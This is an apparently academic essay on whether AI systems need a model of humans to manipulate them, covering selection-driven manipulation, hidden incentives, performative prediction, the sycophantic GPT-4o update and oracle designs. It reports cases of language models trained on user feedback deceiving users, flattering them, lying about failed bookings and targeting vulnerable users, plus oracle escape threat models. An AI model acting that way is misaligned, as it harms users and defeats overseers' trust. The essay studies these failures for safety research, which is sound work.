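Christiano objects to the behaviorist genie for a different reason. He finds it hard to imagine designers who have more or less solved how to control an AI, but whose system becomes dangerous once it starts to model people. He would take that danger as a sign that something was deeply wrong with the system and would probably cause trouble in another way. He also doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness for safety.

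He is right that keeping an assistant ignorant doesn't repair the fault. If our assistant would mislead its overseer as soon as it learned how, it gains something from her false beliefs, and it might seek the same gain another way, such as by disabling the button. Indifference methods try to remove that gain, which would deal with the cause.

Designers don't always know that a fault exists. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about systems that differ from what their designers intended. A second line of defence has some value for such systems, like the wall a factory builds around a chemical tank in case it leaks.

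The comparison with a wall fails in one respect, because a wall holds the liquid from a leaking tank where someone can see it, while ignorance can hide a fault. An assistant that would mislead its overseer if it knew how may behave perfectly in every test. Its designers would then have no reason to look for the fault, and might later give the assistant access to the overseer's email. Ignorance is therefore safest when designers treat it as permanent and separately test what the system would do with information about people. They could run those tests on a copy, with invented people.

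### Does fitted influence need a model?

Everyone in this debate accepts that information about people makes it easier to manipulate them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides experimental evidence for this. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which can base its predictions on earlier events, to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then used this model to train an adversary, a program that tries to steer people towards behaviour the researchers have chosen.

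They did this for three kinds of task, and the adversary succeeded in all of them. The first was a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards which to prefer. The task software got reward information from a separate program before each choice, so the rewards could depend on what the person had done so far. The second task tested whether people could hold back a response, and the third involved social decisions.

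An assistant's model of its overseer can be as shallow as a tally of words and button presses, without representing what she believes or wants. If designers removed only the assistant's explicit model of her beliefs, it would still have enough information to steer her.

The experiments show that a learned model is sufficient for fitted influence in these tasks, but not that it is necessary. An adversary could instead try sequences of rewards on real people and keep the ones that worked. A model lets it make the failed attempts in simulation. An assistant that had to experiment on its overseer would send her odd reports, and she might notice.

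The tasks are also much simpler than reading a report. The adversary influenced people by controlling what happened to them in a game, not by giving them arguments. The people also had no colleague to ask for a second opinion.

### What personal information adds to persuasion

The largest body of evidence on persuasion in words comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed an issue with one of 19 language models, including some of the most advanced as of May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers usually measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group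 that had no persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the conversation to the person:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and her own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party.
- They gave all of this information to a separate model that picked the most persuasive reply.

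Pooled across methods and experiments, personalization added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. For comparison, a model whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, so personal information added about a twentieth of that. Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
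|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Picking the reply with the highest predicted effect, in open models | 2.32 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Information about the individual | 0.43 |

Telling the model to give facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy in the study. Two strategies that draw on psychology, recasting an issue in terms of moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

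The experiments didn't test whether human models matter for persuasion, because every participant talked to a language model that had learned from human text and so drew on a detailed model of people in general. The reply-picking method is another such model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move at each turn, then had it choose from at least 12 possible replies. In open models, it added about five times as much to persuasion as information about the individual did. In models that companies had already trained extensively for conversation, it added only 0.63 points.

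The figure of 0.43 also measures only what the personal information added to the effect of the conversation itself. A participant who objects that a policy is too expensive reveals a concern that the model can address without any other information about her. This may be one reason conversations persuaded people more than fixed messages did, though a conversation also leaves room for more facts.

The participants' personal information consisted of opinions and demographic facts, and the persuasion was over in minutes. But an assistant that has written to the same overseer every week for a year has a record of how she reacted to each report, which is closer to what the adversary exploited in the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues. Personalization based on such a record could have an effect larger than half a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure it.

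Still, their results suggest that some influence would remain if designers succeeded in keeping people out of the system. An assistant without a human model couldn't leave out "delay" because the word alarms the overseer, or choose the 80% figure because percentages reassure managers. But it could still fill a report with thirty claims about the code because its designers asked for detail. Such a report would probably persuade her, and if some of the claims were wrong, it would mislead her. Someone would have to check the claims whether or not the assistant had a model of her.

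## Manipulation that training finds without a model of its target

An assistant can send its overseer reports that exploit her weaknesses without working out what those weaknesses are. Its reports vary a little, partly by chance. She approves some and rejects others, and training makes the assistant more likely to write reports like the approved ones. If she approves soothing reports more often, they become more common. After many rounds, the assistant's style becomes suited to her weaknesses, although no part of the system describes her.

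### Two styles of report

Imagine a program that sends a report to each of 1,000 managers every week, half of them in a plain style and half in a reassuring one. The projects are in the same state either way, but the managers approve 50% of the plain reports and 60% of the reassuring ones. The following week, the program gives each new report the style of a randomly chosen approved one. On average, the share of reassuring reports rises to

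(0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.5) ≈ 55%.

Every round multiplies the odds of a reassuring report by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The share of reassuring reports is 86% after 10 rounds and 97% after 20.

The mix of styles changes slowly when the readers change. If new managers prefer plain reports by the same margin as the old managers preferred the other style, the program needs another 10 rounds to bring that other style's share from 86% back to half.

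Selection can single out a vulnerable minority too, but only if the program has something to recognize them by. Suppose 98% of managers approve 50% of plain reports and 30% of reassuring ones, while the other 2%, who are trainees, approve 50% of plain reports and 90% of reassuring ones. Across all managers, reassuring reports win approval only

0.98 · 30% + 0.02 · 90% ≈ 31%

of the time, so they die out. But if the program copies styles only between readers with the same job title, 95% of the trainees' reports are reassuring after five rounds, compared with 7% of everyone else's. The program needs the job title, or something that goes with it. It doesn't need the information that trainees are easy to reassure.

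### When an outer loop brings an incentive back

Designers might try to prevent such results by making a learner short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from the later effects of its actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether that is enough. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and they built two very simple tests to find out when a learner starts acting on a hidden incentive.

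In one test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It earns:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now but lowers its reward on the next move by a whole point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the learner to count only its current reward. They wanted it to ignore the effect on its next reward, so the correct behaviour in this test is to defect.

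With ordinary training, the learners rarely cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as how fast they learn. Although the reward stayed the same, the learners often cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short.

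The outer loop scores each learner on its reward at the last step of an interval. By then, a learner that has been cooperating earns 0 and a steady defector earns −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The outer loop can favour cooperation even when it scores learners after every step. Suppose five learners are cooperating and one of them switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 once, and the outer loop copies it. On its next move it earns −1/2 because its last move was a defection. That puts it among the lowest scorers, so defection keeps appearing but doesn't take over.

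The other test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both centred on 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying from the next step on. If both targets have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2. A guess just above 0.5 for one target raises the error on that target to about 1.25 and lowers the error on the other to 0. Again, ordinary learners passed, but learners with an outer loop and a large population often failed.

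A Q-learner, which estimates how much reward each move brings, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop. When this learner cooperates, it has usually just cooperated, so it compares the 0 in the table with the −1/2 instead of comparing both moves after the same history. This evidence is weaker because Krueger and colleagues had to arrange the starting conditions; otherwise, the Q-learner always learned to defect.

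Rotating the learners between environments (context swapping) worked much better here than in the recommender simulation. It reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level, although in one setting with 10 learners they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

These learners had no model of people. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the whole policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting, and the predictor is two numbers. But the tests didn't involve people. The learners influenced the spread of a random number, or their own next reward. So the tests show that selection can find a useful way to influence something without any model of it, but they don't show how easily selection would find a way that works on a person.

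Designers can't identify an AI system's incentives from its reward alone. Suppose a company scores each assistant only on whether its overseer approves this week's report, and every quarter replaces its worst assistants with copies of its best. An assistant whose earlier reports made its overseer lenient scores well this week, so the company copies it. An engineer who looked only at the reward would conclude that the assistant gains nothing from making its overseer lenient. To find the incentive, he would have to include the quarterly replacement in his causal influence diagram.

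### Forecasts that make themselves true

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a system that earns reward only for accurate forecasts and so has no apparent reason to influence anyone. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, the problems in the story include forecasts that come true because people act on them, as when stocks rise after the system predicts a rise, and a push towards a world that is easier to predict.

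Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized the phenomenon in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. D(θ) denotes the outcomes that follow when people use a model θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model would predict the outcomes in D(θ) better. It is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower error on D(θ′) than θ has on D(θ).

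Suppose an AI assistant forecasts the probability p that a project will be late. The overseer moves more engineers from that project to others when the forecast is higher, so the true probability of lateness is 0.2 + 0.7p. The designers score each forecast by its squared error, counting a late project as 1 and an on-time one as 0.

| Forecast | Projects that are late | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
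| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 34% | 0.24 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Before anyone uses the forecasts, 20% of projects are late, so the assistant starts by forecasting 20%. That forecast makes 34% of them late. The designers retrain the assistant on the new results, it forecasts 34%, and 44% are late. Both numbers rise until they reach a stable point at 67%, where forecast and outcome agree. The assistant can get there by keeping a running average, without a model of the overseer.

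Ordinary learning tends to reach performatively stable points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an algorithm converges to performative stability if, roughly, its average error becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models converge on the model with the highest error on the outcomes it brings about.

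In our example, the forecast with the lowest error is that every project will be late, and making that forecast causes 90% of them to be late. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, and this forecast scores well because it steers. A company could arrive at it by accident if it gave many teams forecasters with different fixed forecasts and kept the most accurate, which would be the one that always forecasts 100%. That forecaster is also a single number, and a test for false statements would seldom catch it.

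Because the retrained assistant never takes its own influence into account, it settles at 67% late projects instead of 90%. But without its forecasts only 20% would be late, and its results don't reveal this because its forecasts match what happens. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a related, more general point by showing how to construct predictors that shape outcomes, yet whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. To discover the effect in our example, someone would have to withhold the forecasts from some teams and compare the results.

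### Predictors that can foresee their readers

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry about a more capable predictor that can anticipate how people will respond to its forecast. For example, it could predict that forecasting a fall in share prices would lead its users to sell, making the forecast come true. Even if its only goal is the accuracy of its current forecast, such a predictor has an incentive to choose a forecast that makes the outcome nearly certain. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones; Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

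The researchers argue that refusing to act on a forecast of disaster would only give the predictor an incentive to look for predictable futures that *seem* good to whoever reads the forecast. A bad forecast can also come true when nobody wants it to. If shareholders expect a share price to fall, for example, each is better off selling, which lowers the price.

Training on past text doesn't settle whether a language model would behave this way. The model's own forecasts never influenced that text, so training rewarded neither accounting for their influence nor ignoring it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss asking the model to predict the past, or a world in which nobody reads its forecasts. They also consider training a predictor to be "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores how a forecast affects its own chance of coming true. They find this property hard even to define, because a forecast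 can affect the world through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and by changing which questions people ask next.

This theoretical argument concerns a predictor with a detailed model of people, so it isn't evidence about systems that lack one. However, a predictor may need less information about itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a system with only a rough outside view of itself could still make self-fulfilling forecasts if it believes in extremely accurate predictors.

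### Language models and simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported the first detailed experiments on this kind of selection in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model produced the feedback those users might give. The researchers then trained the chat model towards the conversations with especially good feedback and away from those with especially bad feedback.

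They did this in four settings:

- **Therapy:** users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and like replies that support them.
- **Booking:** the model's attempt to book a ticket fails, but users can't see this and dislike hearing about errors.
- **Advice:** users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and give better feedback later if they try it and enjoy it.
- **Politics:** users like replies that agree with them.

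Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the dangers of whatever a user was considering, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, it claimed the booking had succeeded or suggested the user might not want to travel in such weather after all. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

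Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only a minority of vulnerable users. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice and nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers didn't tell it that the vulnerable users were gullible. As with the trainees, it needed only some difference between users that correlated with their feedback.

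Standard tests missed the harm because it was so narrow. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before on tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily).

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead.

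When the researchers let one of these models reason privately before answering a vulnerable user, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This doesn't necessarily show that the model was following a plan, because it hadn't reasoned this way during training, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces an answer. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model was partly repeating in its reasoning the excuses it had learned to give users.

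These language models had already learned a model of humans from their training text. The training method found better replies only by sampling from the language model at random, but even a random sample resembles something a person might write. A program that produced random letters would be unlikely ever to write a sentence that talked someone out of a holiday. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to learn manipulative behaviour just by imitating it. Selection then only had to make such replies more common.

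Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about which paid rater will judge a particular answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. It can tailor them to a user, who reveals information about herself as she talks. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's case for keeping information about people out of a system, at least as a way to prevent it from targeting individuals.

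The main weakness of the experiments is that the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harm. They call the advice setting unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people rated a model's answers and training made the model better at misleading them.

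### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

A change in training had a similar effect on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

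The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also suspected that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. Its account is therefore good evidence that real users received a more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the sycophancy.

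Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing model, using measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went by the users' response. If pleasing people had distorted the reward, it would have distorted this comparison in the same direction. The decision to release was a second round of selection, like the repeated audits that Kumar and Garrabrant describe.

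### What developers found in 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in commercial use, gives more detail on how approval can mislead training. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions mostly agreed with the developers' main measure of quality. But the developers concluded that they shouldn't train a chatbot directly on these predictions, because it could score well without giving better answers:

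- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play or making images, attract a different share of positive ratings, so the predictor can do well by recognizing the use instead of judging the answer.
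- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer.

Flattery can arise this way without any person or machine intending it. A habit of saying thanks at the end of a conversation is enough to reward it. The developers still use the predictors as one of several scores when they generate multiple answers and rank them. That probably reduces the pressure towards flattery, but it still selects answers by predicted approval. A predictor of thumbs-ups is itself a simple model of humans, at the level of message and response.

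The cause of sycophancy in language models is not fully settled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier research in which some sycophantic behaviour increased after training from human feedback. It describes this evidence as mostly observational, and the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the effect of people's preference for agreement from other causes. The paper offers a mathematical account of how training on preferences amplifies sycophancy, and a modified training method that keeps a model from agreeing with users more than it did before this training. The method doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had.

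### The missing case

| Case | Did the system lack a model of people? | Whom did it influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Learners in Krueger and colleagues' two tests | Yes, completely | Nobody |
| Retrained forecaster | Yes | An invented overseer, in arithmetic |
| Predictor in Hubinger and colleagues' argument | No | Imagined readers |
| Models trained by Williams and colleagues | No | Simulated users |
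| GPT-4o update | No | Real users |

None of these systems both lacked a human model and manipulated real people. The claim that selection alone could produce such a system combines evidence from the simple learners, which had no model, and the language models, which had real or realistic targets. This is plausible because selection works the same way in both. None of these studies measured how much slower or cruder the result would be if the variants came from a source with no information about people. A researcher could measure this by having a program randomly change a report template, such as its section order or figure sizes, and keep the versions that readers approve. If those readers came to judge projects less accurately than readers of the original template, selection would have found a weakness in readers that the program did not represent.

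The one-number learners and the retrained forecaster partly support the view that a system needs a human model to notice its own influence, since they influenced their surroundings and contained nothing that could have detected this. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained had plenty of information about people, and their reasoning about a vulnerable user mostly justified the harmful advice as good for him.

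## Whether limiting one's influence takes a model of the person

Those language models show that a model of the person isn't enough to keep a system from manipulating people, but it could still be necessary. A system that must limit its influence has to do so with different readers and at different times, and the same words can reassure one reader and alarm another.

### The argument from control

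A heating system that keeps a room at 20°C in summer and winter has to respond to something that varies with the weather. If it ran for four hours every day, it would keep the room at 20°C only while the weather stayed the same. By the same reasoning, an assistant that limits its effect on its readers has to respond to something that varies with the reader.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the designers require every report to leave its reader's estimate between 55% and 65%. Some readers are engineers, others are new to software, and all of them initially put the chance at 70%.

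| Report | Engineers' estimate afterwards | Newcomers' estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Table of test results | 60% | 72% |
| Long explanation of every failure | 50% | 60% |

Newcomers can't interpret the table, and engineers take a long explanation as a sign of serious trouble. The assistant therefore has to send engineers the table and newcomers the explanation. In general terms, the argument is:

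1. The effect of a message depends on the person who reads it.
2. To keep that effect within bounds for many different people, a system has to send them different messages.
3. A system that reliably sends each person a suitable message must carry information about what suits whom.

The argument fails if one message is safe for everyone. Suppose the designers add a three-line note to the table, which leaves engineers at 61% and newcomers at 63%. The assistant can then send everyone the same report without needing any information about readers, although the designers needed such information to find that report.

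### The good regulator theorem

A much-cited theorem seems to make the argument from control rigorous. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that anyone who controls a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, has to model it. They hoped the result would also give brain science a theoretical basis, because the brain regulates survival.

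In their setting, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state.

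To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. By shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, it could make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy. If the entropy is already as low as possible, the regulator can therefore vary its action in a given state only if the outcome stays the same. It could just as well always use one of those actions.

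Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this rule from states to actions. In the example, the rule is to give engineers the table and newcomers the explanation. It includes no prediction of what a newcomer would make of the table, and no description of her beliefs. If the table with the note suits everyone, the rule assigns every reader the same report and still counts as a model. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this criticism in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, noting that the rule could be trivial. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators aren't models, although these are unnecessarily complex.

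Low entropy is also a poor measure of whether an influence is acceptable. An assistant that left its overseer 95% confident every week, however the project was going, would be a perfect regulator of her confidence.

The paper does draw a useful distinction between correcting an error after it occurs and responding to its cause beforehand. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools, but also when cold air reaches the skin, before the blood has cooled. An assistant could use the first, slower method by asking each reader for her estimate, comparing it with its own, and sending a correction if they differ. It would need her answer, but it wouldn't have to predict how she responds to reports. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of control inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator can act. That matters less for an overseer who makes one decision a week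 and can receive a correction the same afternoon.

### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove a result that uses a much stricter notion of a model. They ask what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so she has to know how the treatment, their diseases and their symptoms affect one another.

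In the formal version, an agent makes one decision and is told about each change to its environment beforehand. It has to decide well under each of a large set of changes, including random mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such problems, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its utility.

The method is to look for mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that after change A, option 1 is better by 3 points, and after change B, option 2 is better by 1 point. If B happens with probability q and A happens otherwise, the agent should switch from option 1 to option 2 when

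3 · (1 − q) = 1 · q,

which is at q = 75%. An observer who sees the switch at 75% learns that the stakes are three to one. Enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the observer recovers an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to an assistant that writes reports. It covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the world that its utility depends on. This includes predicting the overseer's verdict if she never sees the prediction, but not writing a report that she reads before she decides. Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend the theorem, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

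Even then, two other conditions would matter. First, the best decision has to depend on the environment, so the theorem excludes cases where one report is best for everyone. Second, the reconstructed model includes only what affects the agent's utility. If the overseer's beliefs don't affect the assistant's reward, the theorem gives no reason to expect the assistant to model them. But if the designers subtract reward whenever a report moves her estimate too far, her beliefs do affect the reward. An extended theorem would then imply that an assistant that handles every change in her has learned what causes her beliefs. On this reasoning, designers who ask a system to watch its influence on people give it a reason to model them.

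### What agents with long-term goals must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions change their environment. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's many uses.

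Their agents pursue goals with several steps. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem assumes that an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for all goals of up to n steps. Someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

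√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an overseer, p might be the probability that she presses the button after a plain report. One could estimate p by giving the assistant a choice between two goals, such as "she presses after at most 20 of the next 50 plain reports" and "she presses after more than 20". Its choice indicates which is more likely, and repeating the question with other numbers narrows the estimate. If p is 30% and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 10 percentage points for goals of 50 steps and about 2 for goals of 1,000 steps.

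Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An overseer's beliefs fit the theorem's assumptions poorly:

| Assumption | Does it fit an overseer's beliefs? |
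|---|---|
| The agent can observe the whole state. | No. The assistant sees her replies and button presses, but not her beliefs. |
| The probabilities stay the same over time. | Hardly. She learns how to read its reports. |
| Every state can lead back to every other. | Often not. She may never forget that it once misled her. |
| The agent succeeds at a range of goals with several steps. | This depends on the assistant. One that only fills in a template has no such range. |

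*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe everything, which would help with the hidden beliefs. But the kind of model would still depend on what counts as a state. If the states include only reports and button presses, the theorem implies that the assistant has something equivalent to a tally of which reports led to a press, not that it has a model of what the overseer thinks.

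Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals don't need a world model. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't reveal any of the transition probabilities. But if the agent's goal is that nobody presses the button next, an optimal agent still picks the most soothing report, meaning the one least likely to lead to a press, and it needs only a ranking of reports to do so.

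### A system that says nothing

A system that never sends a message influences no one through messages, whoever the readers are and however their circumstances change, and it needs no model of anyone to do this. In Conant and Ashby's terms, it follows a rule that assigns silence to every state. Limiting one's influence therefore does not always require a model of the person.

One objection is that silence can influence people too. If the overseer expects a warning when something goes wrong, she will take a quiet week as good news. But in that case the system has a channel, and silence is one of the messages it can send. The counterexample requires a system that has no such channel, and an overseer who knows this. (The system can still affect her in other ways, for example through the code it writes.)

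A silent system is also useless as a source of information, which gives the argument from control some force again. In the earlier example, silence had no influence because it kept every reader at 70%, but it also left them all 10 points too optimistic. The designers required accurate estimates, and only a report can provide those. A model of the person is therefore needed only when a system has to be useful through what it tells people, and even then someone other than the system may be able to do the modelling.

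### Limiting what a system can say

Designers can write a short list of answers, check how people respond to each, and let the system only choose among them. The number of possible messages determines how much information a choice can carry. A choice among 8 prepared answers carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A free text of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, can carry

1,000 · log₂ 27 ≈ 4,755 bits.

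Designers can test 8 answers on a group of readers in an afternoon. They could never test 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ texts, so they would have to rely on the system, or on general rules, to avoid the harmful ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade its users to release it. The oracle can't give that answer if it isn't on the list of allowed answers. Instead of writing a list, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

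A limit on bits restricts how many different things a system can say, but not how large an effect each one can have. For example, a wrong "yes" to the question "Is it safe to continue?" is only one bit, but it could lead the overseer to continue when it is unsafe.

A one-bit forecast can also do harm by causing the outcome it predicts. In the earlier example of an assistant that forecasts whether a project will be late, the overseer moved engineers away from projects that looked likely to fail. If the assistant says "on time", 20% of projects are late, so it is right 80% of the time. If it says "late", 90% are late, so it is right more often. An assistant rewarded for correct answers will therefore say "late", which raises the share of late projects from 20% to 90%.

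Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions of this kind. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle gave no answer. This question fails their test because, without a forecast, 20% of projects would be late, so the best answer would be "on time". But to apply the test, the designers have to predict how people will respond to each answer, so they need a model of the readers, although the oracle might not.

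Short answers can also add up. Suppose designers believe that any 5-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest, the two halves could together form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want designers to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also want each oracle to care only about its next answer. A system that planned over a whole year could use far more than 5 bits, since a weekly choice among 8 answers adds up to 156.

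### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length. Occasionally and at random, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy. Users see all the other answers, but the oracle gets no reward for them.

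The oracle can therefore earn reward only when its answer influenced nobody. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer. The forecasting assistant would forecast that 20% of projects will be late. The overseer would read this and move a few engineers, and 34% would be late. The forecast would be wrong by 14 points, but the assistant would have had no reason to steer her.

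Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned between 0 and 25, depending on its place in the list. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions, so its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

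That is sometimes what the user wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where the ideal answer is a prediction that people prevent from coming true by acting on it. The paper describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide any real ones.

A counterfactual oracle doesn't need to predict how its readers will respond to it. It may still need a lot of information about people, for example to forecast share prices, but the design removes its reason to use that information to influence its readers.

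The method works only for questions that an automatic system can check later, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. An explanation of *why* tests fail, for example, would be hard to score automatically. To find out whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. When the mechanism hides an answer, users also must not put the question to another oracle, because the original oracle could then expect people to act on the other one's answer. Feedback is also slow. If the mechanism hides 5% of the answers from an assistant that gives one answer a week, only two or three a year get a score.

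### Asking about a different report

A person can't judge the assistant's work without reading some of it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that affects the person from the one she judges. At each step, the system independently draws two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and it learns only from that feedback.

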